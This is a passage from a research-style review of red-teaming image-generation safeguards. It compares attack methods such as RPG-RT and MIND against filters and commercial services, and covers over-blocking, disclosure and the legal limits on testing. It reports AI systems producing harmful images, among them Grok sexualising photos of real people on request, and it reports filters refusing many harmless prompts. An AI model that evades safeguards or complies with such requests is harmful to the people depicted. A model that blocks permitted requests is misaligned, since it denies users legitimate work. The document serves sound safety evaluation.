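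Newer image filters can follow a written policy. ShieldGemma 2, which Google's ShieldGemma Team (2025) describes in *ShieldGemma 2*, is a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. It receives a picture and a policy, such as a ban on gratuitous gore, and answers whether the picture violates it. The score comes from the model's log-probabilities for "Yes" (Y) and "No" (N):

score = (e^(Y/T) + α) / (e^(Y/T) + e^(N/T) + 2α)

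The constant T controls how sharply the score responds to the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No", and α pulls the score towards 0.5. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2. With T = 1, the score is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 when α = 0, and 0.7 / 1.0 = 0.70 when α = 0.1. An operator can change the policy or the threshold without retraining the model, but the team trained it only on sexual, dangerous and violent content.

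### Checks during generation

A filter that checks only finished pictures wastes the computing power spent on every picture it blocks. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts three checks inside the generation process. A small classifier reads the prompt's embedding, which the image model needs anyway, and grades the prompt as unsafe, risky or benign. InGuard blocks unsafe prompts. For risky ones, it weakens the parts of the embedding that point towards forbidden concepts, to try to produce a harmless picture instead of a refusal. On five open image models, this made 29.9% to 67.6% of the harmful pictures harmless.

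The last check examines a preview of the picture about halfway through. These image models move from noise, x₀, towards a picture, x₁. At time t, which runs from 0 to 1, the intermediate state is:

xₜ = t × x₁ + (1 − t) × x₀

The model predicts the direction of travel, v = x₁ − x₀. Rearranging gives an estimate of the finished picture:

x₁ = xₜ + (1 − t) × v

Suppose one entry is 2 in the noise and 10 in the finished picture. At t = 0.25 its value is 4, v is 8, and the estimate is 4 + 0.75 × 8 = 10. A real model predicts v imperfectly, so the preview is approximate, but the detector's average F1 score still came within 1.71 percentage points of the score of a detector that saw finished pictures. Stopping a harmful picture at this stage saves at least half of the drawing steps.

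### RPG-RT's results by type of defence

The table shows the per-image success rates Cao and colleagues measured for nudity, alongside the best rate among the six other methods they tested.

| Defence | Type | RPG-RT | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Prompt filter | 80.98% | 34.56% |
| Text classifier | Prompt filter | 63.19% | 43.12% |
| GuardT2I | Prompt filter | 32.49% | 25.69% |
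| Image classifier | Image filter | 86.32% | 79.54% |
| Classifier on CLIP embeddings | Image filter | 63.23% | 43.51% |
| Built-in checker | Image filter | 43.16% | 14.91% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | Concept removal | 76.95% | 72.46% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | Concept removal | 41.15% | 44.88% |
| ESD | Concept removal | 62.91% | 32.14% |
| Negative prompt | Concept removal | 82.98% | 22.04% |
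| SafeGen | Concept removal | 55.12% | 29.72% |
| AdvUnlearn | Concept removal | 40.35% | 1.93% |
| DUO | Concept removal | 47.05% | 18.42% |
| SAFREE | Concept removal | 95.02% | 64.42% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Aligned model | 97.85% | 73.72% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Aligned model | 97.26% | 60.04% |
| SafetyDPO | Aligned model | 80.25% | 72.39% |
| Built-in checker and Safe Latent Diffusion | Two defences | 34.17% | 14.56% |
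| The same two and the text classifier | Three defences | 13.89% | 5.67% |

RPG-RT had the highest success rate against every defence except Safe Latent Diffusion at its maximum setting, where Ring-A-Bell did slightly better. Its rates ranged from 32% to 86% against single filters and from 40% to 95% against concept removal, an overlap too large to show that either type of defence is clearly stronger. The aligned models did worst, with rates from 80% to 98%. This may be partly because they have no filter to block requests, so every attempt returns a picture that could count as a success.

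The built-in checker looks strong here, with the second-lowest rate among single filters, although it did poorly in the tests by Cheng and colleagues. The table covers only nudity, the one kind of content the checker is designed to detect. Two defences can rank in the opposite order for other content. For nudity, RPG-RT succeeded far less often against GuardT2I than against the strong setting of Safe Latent Diffusion. For pictures of politicians, it succeeded 41.00% of the time against GuardT2I and 10.56% against Safe Latent Diffusion.

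The table also leaves out how many harmless requests each defence spoils. A filter that blocked every request would have an attack success rate of zero, so GuardT2I's low rate alone does not show that it is the best filter.

In 2026, Yang and colleagues tested MIND, the method that infers a system's defences, against Qwen3Guard, a 2025 safety model that screened the prompts. MIND succeeded on all 95 sexual prompts, whether Vicuna or Llama wrote its rewrites. On violent prompts, it succeeded on 78% with Vicuna and 97% with Llama. These rates are per prompt, so they are not comparable with those in the table.

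Qwen3Guard did worse on sexual content than the older text classifier. Against the classifier, MIND succeeded on 80% of prompts with Vicuna and 88.42% with Llama. MMA-Diffusion, which produces garbled text, also succeeded on every sexual prompt against Qwen3Guard, but on only 42.11% against the classifier. So a newer guard isn't necessarily a better filter for image prompts.

### What stacking adds

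Operators can stack defences so that a harmful request must get past all of them. If the layers failed independently, an attack's success rate against the stack would be the product of its success rates against each layer. For RPG-RT against the built-in checker and Safe Latent Diffusion, this gives 0.4316 × 0.7695, or about 33.2%. The next table shows the same calculation for both methods.

| Stack | Search | If independent | Measured |
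|---|---|---|---|
| Checker and Safe Latent Diffusion | RPG-RT, per image | 33.2% | 34.17% |
| | MIND with Vicuna, per prompt | 49.9% | 57.89% |
| | MIND with Llama, per prompt | 44.5% | 46.32% |
| The same two and the text classifier | RPG-RT, per image | 21.0% | 13.89% |
| | MIND with Vicuna, per prompt | 39.9% | 24.21% |
| | MIND with Llama, per prompt | 39.4% | 18.95% |

With two layers, the measured success rates are close to or somewhat above the product of the rates for each layer alone. For MIND, the checker added almost no protection. With Vicuna as the writer, MIND succeeded on 53 of 95 prompts against Safe Latent Diffusion alone and 55 with the checker added. Pictures that come through Safe Latent Diffusion may already be mild enough to pass the checker.

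Adding the text classifier had a much larger effect. It reduced RPG-RT's rate by 59%, although the classifier alone stopped only 37% of tries. A likely reason is that Safe Latent Diffusion steers the picture away from nudity, so a prompt needs strong wording to overcome it, and a text classifier detects strong wording. Neither team tested these two layers without the checker, so this explanation remains a guess.

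The results support combining defences that work at different stages, but they do not show that the combination is safe. RPG-RT still succeeded in about one try in seven against all three layers. If every try had that chance independently, someone who tried five times would have a 53% chance of succeeding at least once. MIND used at most a few dozen queries per prompt, and a longer search might have found more failures. Both teams tested combined defences only on sexual content, and extra layers cannot stop content that none of them covers.

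Stacking also adds to over-blocking. If three filters each block 5% of harmless requests independently, together they block 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

### Fixed test sets and adaptive searches

Developers usually test a filter on a fixed collection of prompts. Yang, Gao and colleagues tested GuardT2I on six collections, four from attack methods and two written by people, and report an average AUROC of 96.77%, compared with 91.51% for OpenAI's moderation service. AUROC is the probability that a filter gives a randomly chosen adversarial prompt a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It doesn't measure the share of prompts the filter blocks, which depends on the score threshold.

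A filter that misses only 2% of adversarial prompts will still let through at least one of 100 independent rewrites about 87% of the time. A method such as RPG-RT does better than random sampling because it learns from each response, so its later prompts resemble the prompts in the fixed collection less and less.

GuardT2I's results fit this account. Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion, which both supplied prompts for the fixed test, succeeded against it in 0.00% and 3.65% of tries in the experiments by Cao and colleagues. The two methods with the highest success rates, FLIRT and RPG-RT, were not in the fixed test. Both use language models to write their prompts. GuardT2I compares each prompt with a reconstruction of it, which works best on garbled text because fluent prompts produce less of a mismatch.

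GuardT2I's developers argue that attackers who know how the filter works face a dilemma, because a prompt that agrees with its own reconstruction and avoids explicit words will usually lose its harmful content. RPG-RT's results suggest that this dilemma makes attacks harder but not impossible. Its success rate was lower against GuardT2I than against any other single filter, but it still produced harmful pictures in almost a third of tries.

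*SafeGuider* (2025) reports a similar test of another prompt filter, which relies on the embedding of the end-of-prompt marker. Its developers extended MMA-Diffusion's search to target the filter as well. Most prompts that evaded detection produced only safe images. This test gives better evidence than a fixed collection of prompts, but it covers only one kind of search. *AEIOU* (2024), which presents another defence, cautions that robustness to one family of attacks may not extend to prompts made in a different way.

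Old attack prompts can also make a new image model look safer than it is. Wang and colleagues tested five current open models, without a guardrail, on several published prompt collections. MMA-Diffusion's prompts produced pornographic pictures 1.24% to 25.53% of the time, compared with 30.50% to 76.92% for prompts that described real pictures and had no adversarial optimisation. MMA-Diffusion's developers had optimised their prompts for earlier models, so a low score on them is weak evidence that a newer model is safe.

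InGuard's results need the same caution. With InGuard, 97.9% to 98.8% of 10,000 requests ended safely, but about half would have done so without any guardrail. On the Z-Image-Turbo model, the share of harmful results fell from 49.03% to 1.77%, so about 3.6% of the harmful results remained. The researchers kept the training and test prompts separate but built both with the same process. They did not run an adaptive search and list robustness to adversarial rewriting as future work.

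### When the filter and the judge share blind spots

If a red-team's judge is a classifier similar to the filter, it may miss the same harmful pictures.

Suppose an image model generates 100 harmful pictures and the filter blocks 80, so 20 reach the user. A judge that catches 80% of harmful pictures, and whose errors are independent of the filter's, would find 16 of the 20. A judge identical to the filter would find none, and the measured success rate would be zero. Most real pairs of classifiers fall in between. Correcting the measured rate requires knowing the judge's accuracy on the pictures the filter let through, not just its overall accuracy.

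Shared training data can cause this problem even when the two classifiers have different designs. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) explains that Q16's training images contained little or no explicit nudity, so it classified sexual content poorly. The researchers therefore added NudeNet as a second classifier. They chose not to use Stable Diffusion's built-in checker because it produced many false alarms.

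Cao and colleagues avoided the most obvious form of the problem by judging nudity with NudeNet, which was not one of the six filters they tested. Two nudity detectors may still both struggle with the same unusual styles. Such shared errors lower the measured success rate, while the false alarms that RPG-RT can learn to exploit raise it, and the two effects may not cancel out.

A similar problem can affect a developer's evaluation of its own filter. Gemini labelled ShieldGemma 2's training pictures, and Google's pipeline generated the main test set. ShieldGemma 2 reached an F1 score of 88.6% for sexual content on that set, but only 64.2% on pictures from UnsafeBench, an outside collection that Google relabelled under its own policy. Some of the gap could come from the two sets having different shares of harmful pictures, which affects F1. Still, the internal test score is a poor guide to how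 the filter will perform elsewhere.

### Harmless requests that filters block

Cheng and colleagues built OVERT to measure over-blocking. It contains harmless prompts that touch on sensitive subjects, and harmful counterparts for comparison. A response to a harmful prompt counts as safe if the service refuses or if at least two of three vision-language models classify the picture as harmless.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
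|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 with an image checker | 2.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL·E 3 through the API | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| DALL·E 3 through ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |

Safer systems tended to refuse more harmless prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.898 across systems and broad types of content. But DALL·E 3 through the API was both safer and less restrictive than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro, so a better filter can reduce both unsafe outputs and unnecessary refusals.

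The refusals also reflect how the filters work. FLUX1.1 Pro, which relies on an image checker, refused 86.5% of harmless prompts about violence but only 3.0% of those about public information on organisations. For illegal activities, it refused harmless prompts more often than harmful ones (72.5% versus 58.4%).

These rates overstate how often the systems refuse ordinary users' prompts, because Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, often refused, and ran FLUX1.1 Pro at its strictest setting. The systems they tested are also old.

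*IMPLICIT-Bench*, a test of stereotypes that Dai, Liu and colleagues published in September 2026, provides more recent figures. They sent 5,493 requests to each of two current services, using neutral prompts that described a scene without naming the characteristic under study, such as a person's race. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned no picture for 0.3% of the requests, while Google's Nano Banana 2 returned none for 21.2% (1,165 requests).

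Most of the missing pictures came from prompts built on stereotypes about race, religion or profession. These prompts make up about 65% of the benchmark, so the service is not necessarily more cautious about those subjects. Some pictures may also be missing for reasons other than filtering. If filters were responsible, they blocked about a fifth of a set of requests that asked for nothing forbidden.

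Even a low rate of over-blocking can affect many people, because most requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful requests but wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would correctly block 950 and wrongly block 49,950, so about 98% of the requests it blocked would be harmless.

Changing how a system responds to suspicious prompts can reduce how often it disrupts harmless requests. InGuard blocked or noticeably altered 2.6% to 4.5% of harmless requests, compared with 9.3% to 10.6% for a conventional pair of prompt and image filters, at about the same level of safety. Part of the difference may come from the thresholds, since Wang and colleagues set InGuard's separately for each image model but used the same prompt thresholds for the conventional filters on every model.

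### Whether repairs last

Developers can use red-teaming results to add words to a blocklist, retrain a filter on the prompts or pictures it got wrong, or retrain the image model itself.

To improve its filter, the ShieldGemma Team generated prompts that an earlier version, ShieldGemma 1, had classified differently from a much larger model, and added pictures made from them to the training data. On a fixed test set, the F1 score rose from 91.3% to 93.7% for dangerous content and from 82.3% to 85.0% for violence, but did not change for sexual content. Most of the improvement came from blocking fewer harmless pictures. For violence, precision rose from 76.1% to 80.3%, while recall rose only from 89.6% to 90.4%.

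The image models retrained in DREAM also resisted some prompts they had not seen in training. But those prompts came from fixed sets too, so the test could not show what a new search would find.

AdvUnlearn offers better evidence, because its developers trained it against one kind of search and other researchers later attacked it with different ones. RPG-RT still succeeded in 40.35% of tries, but the training did help. Both RPG-RT and ICER succeeded less often against AdvUnlearn than against ESD, which had no such training.

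Rerunning old prompts is a poor test of a repair because the developers may have trained on them. Generating new prompts with an old prompt writer is only slightly better. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that changing one filter threshold could reduce a trained writer's success rate to zero, but this drop may only mean that the writer no longer suited its target.

A stronger test would be to train a new prompt writer against the repaired system, with the same number of queries as before, and score the results with a judge that was not used in the search or the repair. The developers would also need to measure over-blocking before and after the repair, since a repair that only makes a filter stricter could lower the success rate by refusing more harmless requests.

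## What tests of commercial services show

Cao and colleagues designed RPG-RT for commercial services, but most of their evidence comes from 19 systems that they ran themselves. They tested only three commercial services, with ten prompts. In 2026, Yang and colleagues tested MIND on newer services and reported success with most of their prompts. In OpenAI's tests of its own image generator, however, only 1% to 2% of adversarial prompts led to a harmful picture.

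### RPG-RT on three services

Cao and colleagues tested DALL·E 3, Leonardo.ai and a hosted version of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), an image model with public weights. They used ten nudity prompts and used NudeNet to judge the images. At their usual 30 tries per prompt, each method had 300 tries on each service, and the counts in the table are based on that total.

| Method | Success rate on DALL·E 3 | Harmful images in 300 tries |
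|---|---|---|
| RPG-RT | 31.33% | 94 |
| SneakyPrompt | 4.67% | 14 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.67% | 2 |
| FLIRT | 0.00% | 0 |

SneakyPrompt did better on the other two services, with rates of 22.67% on Leonardo.ai and 11.67% on SDXL. Cao and colleagues report that RPG-RT at least doubled every other method's rate on both, which means it reached at least about 45% on Leonardo.ai and 23% on SDXL.

The 31.33% rate on DALL·E 3 is uncertain because the test used only ten prompts, with 30 tries each. The 94 harmful images came from at least four prompts, since three could supply at most 90, but they could have come from all ten. If every try were independent, the standard error would be about 2.7 percentage points. If all 30 tries with a prompt always had the same outcome, there would in effect be only ten observations, and the standard error would be about 15 points. The real uncertainty lies between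 the two. RPG-RT's lead over SneakyPrompt is more reliable than either method's rate, because both methods started from the same prompts.

RPG-RT also used more queries than some other methods. At its usual settings, it takes 3,000 queries to train on ten prompts, while SneakyPrompt would use about 500 and Ring-A-Bell none. But FLIRT found nothing, even though it would use about 10,000, so the number of queries alone does not explain RPG-RT's result.

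NudeNet's errors are a bigger concern. If about two-thirds of its flags were correct, as in the human-labelled DALL·E 3 sample from Kharlapenko and colleagues, about 63 of the 94 images would be real successes, a rate of 21%. Their rerun of RPG-RT with a stricter judge suggests the true rate could be much lower.

RPG-RT's success rate on DALL·E 3 was close to its 32.49% against GuardT2I, a single research filter, and more than twice its 13.89% against three combined defences. The tests used different prompts, so they can't be used to rank the safeguards, but the result doesn't suggest that DALL·E 3's were much stronger than those researchers can build from publicly available components. OpenAI has since withdrawn DALL·E 3. Anyone can still download SDXL, but a hosted version may have different filters from the one in the study.

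### MIND on newer services

Yang and colleagues also tested SDXL and three closed services: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 and Alibaba's Wan 2.5. They used 95 sexual prompts from the I2P collection and reported per-prompt success rates. MMA-Diffusion was the best of the six other methods on all four.

| Service | MIND with Vicuna | MIND with Llama | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
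| SDXL | 97.89% | 97.89% | 63.16% |
| Wan 2.5 | 77.89% | 91.58% | 30.53% |
| Seedream 5.0 | 73.68% | 86.32% | 32.63% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.05% | 70.52% | 22.11% |

Gemini 3 Pro resisted best, but MIND still succeeded with 67 of the 95 prompts, or 55 if the picture also had to match the request.

Replacing Vicuna with Llama as the model that writes prompts raised MIND's success rate by 9 to 14 percentage points on the closed services. Against the concept removal and alignment methods tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Llama did no better than Vicuna and usually did worse. A tester who chose between the models by their results on open systems could therefore underestimate how often a closed service fails.

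MIND succeeded more often on every commercial service than against ESD, where its rate was 36.84% with either writer. This doesn't show that ESD protects users better than Google's safeguards do, because ESD alters an old image model that may fail to draw a scene for reasons unrelated to safety. A newer model follows instructions more closely, so it is more likely to draw the harmful scene once a prompt gets through.

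SneakyPrompt succeeded on only 1 of the 95 prompts against Gemini 3 Pro and 2 against Seedream 5.0. A company that tested its service only with SneakyPrompt might conclude that the service was nearly secure.

### OpenAI's tests of its own service

OpenAI tests its image generators with prompts it writes to elicit pictures that break its rules. In the results for ChatGPT Images 2.5, each prompt has one of three outcomes: a safe picture, a block by the safeguards, or a harmful picture that the user would have seen. Images 2.5 comes in two versions, Sunburst and Flare. OpenAI ran the same test on Images 2.0 for comparison.

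| Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Harmful picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |

Both new versions produced more safe pictures and needed fewer blocks than Images 2.0, and these differences are statistically significant. Both also showed fewer harmful pictures, but those differences are not statistically significant.

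OpenAI used an exact McNemar test, which suits two models tested on the same prompts. It ignores prompts with the same outcome on both models. Suppose b prompts fail only on the old model and c, a smaller number, fail only on the new one. If the models were equally safe, each of these prompts would be equally likely to fall in either group, so the probability of a split at least this uneven is:

p = 2 × [C(b + c, 0) + C(b + c, 1) + … + C(b + c, c)] / 2^(b + c)

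The results for sexual content show how little a small test can establish. Harmful pictures fell from 2.07% of prompts on Images 2.0 to 0.52% on Sunburst. OpenAI gives percentages without counts, but all its figures for this category fit a set of 193 prompts, with four failures on the old model and one on the new. If these were five different prompts, p would be 2 × (1 + 5) / 32, or about 0.38, meaning that a difference this large would often arise by chance.

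The overall rates fit 51, 34 and 44 failures out of 3,112 prompts. If these counts are right, no more than about ten prompts can have failed on both Images 2.0 and Sunburst, because a larger overlap would have made the drop statistically significant. Most of Sunburst's failures would then come from prompts that produced no harmful picture on the older model. Either the new version introduced new weaknesses or the same prompt can fail on one try and pass on another. Either way, rerunning only the prompts that failed last time would miss most of the current failures.

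Results varied widely by type of content. The last column of this table gives the share of harmful pictures that the safeguards stopped, assuming that every blocked request would otherwise have produced one.

| Category, Images 2.5 Sunburst | Safe picture | Blocked | Harmful picture shown | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99.4% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97.1% |
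| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96.2% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95.2% |
| Political content | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96.3% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 93.8% |
| Other wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78.1% |
| Religious figures, fakes of real people and others | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 93.6% |

The service blocked 89.1% of sexual prompts but only about 9% of political ones, so an outside tester would see mostly refusals for sexual prompts and mostly harmless pictures for political ones. The safeguards worked best on sexual content, which outside testers also study most, and worst on wrongdoing, where they missed more than a fifth of the harmful pictures. This may be because a forged document or a set of dangerous instructions can look ordinary. Zhu and colleagues found that dedicated detectors caught less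 than half of the pictures that are harmful because of how someone could use them.

The perfect score for extremism means little, because its percentages fit only 39 prompts. Images 2.0 failed on one of them.

### How OpenAI's own rates differ

In an earlier test of Images 2.0, in April 2026, OpenAI generated 3,112 pictures in the standard mode, judged 685 of them harmful, and found that its safeguards missed 27. Those 27 were 0.87% of all the pictures, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0 in the September test. The difference between the model's two measured rates is larger than the September difference between Images 2.0 and Sunburst.

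Both tests appear to have used the same number of prompts, but OpenAI doesn't explain why the results differ. The company may have changed the grader, the safeguards or the prompts. Its April grader combined ten judgements of each picture and counted a violation only when they reached a consensus. This rule can miss real violations. If consensus meant that all ten had to agree, and each judgement had an independent 95% chance of identifying a real violation, the grader would count only about 60% of them (0.95^10).

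In the April results, the image check alone caught 87.3% of the harmful pictures, and the prompt check alone would have caught 77.2%. If their errors were independent, the two together would miss 0.127 × 0.228, or 2.9%. They missed 3.9%, so their errors are only slightly correlated.

Thinking mode produced far fewer harmful pictures than standard mode, but the safeguards missed 12.5% of them, compared with 3.9% in standard mode. This is probably because the training had prevented the obvious violations and left the subtle ones. As a result, the share of all pictures that were harmful and would have reached users undetected hardly changed, at 0.84% in thinking mode and 0.87% in standard mode.

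None of these figures covers Images 2.6, the current version.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

OpenAI's 1.09% and MIND's 70.52% come from tests that count different things on different companies' services. The difference between them therefore doesn't measure hidden risk, and their ratio doesn't show that OpenAI's service is 65 times as safe as Google's.

OpenAI's September results give one outcome for each prompt, while MIND keeps revising a prompt for up to ten rounds with five versions per round. Suppose a sexual prompt had a 0.52% chance of producing a harmful picture on each try, as in OpenAI's test of Sunburst. If tries were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 would be:

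1 − (1 − 0.0052)^50 ≈ 23%

Repeated attempts alone could therefore raise a success rate of half a percent to almost a quarter. That figure would be lower if successes were clustered in a few prompts, and higher if the search were adaptive. OpenAI wrote its prompts to be difficult but notes that its findings apply to a fixed set of prompts.

RPG-RT's 31.33% is a per-image rate, so the number of tries doesn't inflate it in the same way. But its prompt writer may have learned from thousands of the same service's responses before the final test. A fairer comparison would start RPG-RT from OpenAI's prompts and count successes before and after training.

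The teams also define harm differently. OpenAI applies its own policy, while Cao et al. and Yang et al. rely mainly on NudeNet. If NudeNet flags a classical nude painting, the attack could count as a success even if the operator allows such images. A humiliating fake of a real person in underwear could break OpenAI's rules without showing any body part that NudeNet flags. The success rates that outside researchers report can therefore be too high for some kinds of images and too low for others.

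OpenAI's overall rate also depends on its mix of prompts. Sexual content makes up about 6% of the set if the estimated counts are right, but it made up all of the commercial tests of RPG-RT and MIND. If OpenAI had included more prompts about wrongdoing, its overall rate would have been higher without any change in the service. Applying the 1.09% rate to the 4 billion images that users generate each week would not give a sound estimate of how many harmful pictures reach the public, because most of those users are not trying to break the rules.

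Independent benchmarks help to separate some of these effects because they usually combine fixed prompts with an outside judge. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* tested Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 on the public benchmark T2ISafety. The share of safe results was 52% for Nano Banana Pro and 40% for Seedream 4.5, and both models did badly on violent and disturbing content. Adaptive searching cannot account for these failure rates, so differences in policy, judge and prompts may matter just as much. These services may also have weaker safeguards than OpenAI's, but testing that would require running all of them on the same prompts with the same judge.

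The two models also failed in different ways. Nano Banana Pro tended to draw a milder picture than requested without saying so. Seedream 4.5 tended either to block the request or to return a highly toxic or disturbing image. This difference would affect how many comparisons RPG-RT could learn from. If 27 of 30 rewrites produced harmless images and three produced harmful ones, its rules would order all 435 pairs. If the service refused those 27 instead, the rules would order only 84. Most of the additional pairs would compare two harmless images, so training on them would not necessarily help the prompt writer succeed more often.

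### Harm that needs no elaborate search

Adaptive methods find failures that simple requests miss, but simple requests have also produced some of the worst failures. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, to undress or sexualise people in photographs that others had posted. Many of the requests were short and direct, and Grok published the edited pictures as public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some that appeared to show children.

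X first let only paying subscribers generate images in replies, then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. A success rate from RPG-RT would have added little, because the service was openly carrying out the requests. It would have been more useful to measure how often it complied with plain requests and how many people were making them.

The episode also falls outside what RPG-RT tests. Cao and colleagues start with text and look for nudity, while Grok's users started with a photograph of a real person and often asked for revealing clothes. The harm came from the lack of consent, which no detector can identify from the finished picture. Benchmarks that include picture editing, such as the one by Lee and colleagues, come closer to testing this misuse.

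Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) describes a way around ChatGPT's safeguards that produced sexualised pictures of fictional and real people. Later, the BBC reported on an investigation in which slight changes to a humorous prompt led ChatGPT to produce graphic violence and sexualised images. According to CybersecAsia's *Generative AI chatbot found to autonomously generate violent images from benign prompts*, the changed prompts did not explicitly ask for such content, and the failures occurred despite safeguards added after disclosures in January 2026.

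The BBC's examples resemble the failures that ART and FGPI test for, in which harmless wording produces a harmful picture. They also involved the chatbot's memory of the conversation, which a test that sends each prompt separately would miss.

### The cost of testing, and changes during a test

Outside testers pay for their queries. At an assumed price of $0.10 per image, RPG-RT's 9,000 training queries for 30 prompts would cost $900, compared with $150 for SneakyPrompt and $3,000 for FLIRT. A university laboratory could afford any of these for one service, but testing several services, categories and versions would soon become expensive.

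Speed is less of an obstacle. OpenAI says Images 2.6 can generate a low-quality image in as little as six seconds. At that speed, 9,000 consecutive queries would take 15 hours, close to the 13.5 hours that the queries took in the RPG-RT experiments. Limits on requests per minute could make this much longer.

Account suspension can disrupt a test more than query fees do. If the operator suspends the account after 2,000 queries, the tester is left with a partly trained prompt writer and a success rate that is probably too low. Opening new accounts to continue may break the terms of service. Reporting only completed tests can also mislead readers, because the most closely monitored services are the most likely to stop a test early.

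The service can also change during a test. OpenAI released Images 2.0, 2.5 and 2.6 within about six and a half months, and an operator can adjust a filter at any time without releasing a new version. For RPG-RT, a change halfway through training would mix preferences from two systems. Testers can watch for changes by sending a fixed set of control prompts every day. If the refusal rate jumps from 20% to 60%, for example, they should not average the earlier and later results together. They should also record the date, model version, moderation setting and route for every query.

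### Reporting what testers find

Cao and colleagues say they will disclose their findings to the companies and require people to request access to the code and unsafe results. This limits misuse but also makes the findings harder to check. Other researchers would need the 94 images from DALL·E 3 to find out how many NudeNet had misclassified. An independent reviewer with controlled access could rescore the images without making them public.

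Security researchers usually tell a company about a flaw before they publish it, to allow time for a fix. Mindgard found a flaw in ChatGPT on 1 January 2026, reported it to OpenAI on 28 January and published 22 days later, on 19 February. That may be enough time to block a particular prompt, but retraining a filter and checking it for over-blocking can take longer.

What counts as a fix is also less clear here than for most software flaws. A programmer can correct the line of code that causes a crash and rerun the same input to confirm the repair, but an image service may refuse a reported prompt and still accept hundreds of variations. For a method like RPG-RT, the most useful thing to give the operator is therefore the trained prompt writer, along with its training settings and a sample of human-checked images. The operator can then generate new variations and retrain the writer after making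 repairs.

In 2024, a group led by Shayne Longpre proposed that companies offer a legal and technical safe harbour to researchers who test their systems. Companies would promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules. They would also protect those researchers' accounts from suspension, for example by letting independent institutions vet applicants.

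Account protection matters more for adaptive methods than for small manual tests, because an adaptive method needs thousands of queries. This protection also creates a risk, since someone could pose as a researcher to get around enforcement. Vetting reduces that risk, but a company that does its own vetting can turn away critics, which is a good reason to have an outside body do it.

### Testing for child sexual abuse imagery

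A company's promise cannot protect a tester from criminal law, which matters most for sexual images of children. Generating a single such image can be a crime, even if the purpose is to show that a safeguard failed. In almost any other category, a tester can generate harmful images, count them and store them securely.

US federal law prohibits producing and possessing child sexual abuse material, including computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from photographs of a real child. The law has had no general exception for safety testing. A narrow defence covers people who possess fewer than three such images and promptly destroy them or report them to the authorities, but a method that generates thousands of images could not rely on it.

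Making such an image is also an offence under British law, even if it only looks like a photograph. In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can produce this material. It would not allow independent researchers to run such tests on their own initiative.

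These laws also affect tests that have nothing to do with children. A search for adult nudity can produce a picture of someone who looks under 18, and NudeNet detects body parts but does not estimate age. A tester who leaves RPG-RT running overnight could end up possessing illegal images without looking for them. Choosing starting prompts carefully and checking apparent age automatically can reduce this risk, but both can fail. Testers need legal advice and a plan for reporting illegal images before they begin.

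The public therefore depends mostly on what companies and authorised organisations disclose about this category. OpenAI says it runs several sets of evaluations for high-risk content involving minors, but its published results for Images 2.5 have no separate row for them. Its safety page also lists a model card for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse images. Outsiders cannot lawfully test this category, but authorised testers could give them some evidence by publishing failure rates, the number of prompts and the type of safeguard that failed, without releasing any prompts or pictures.
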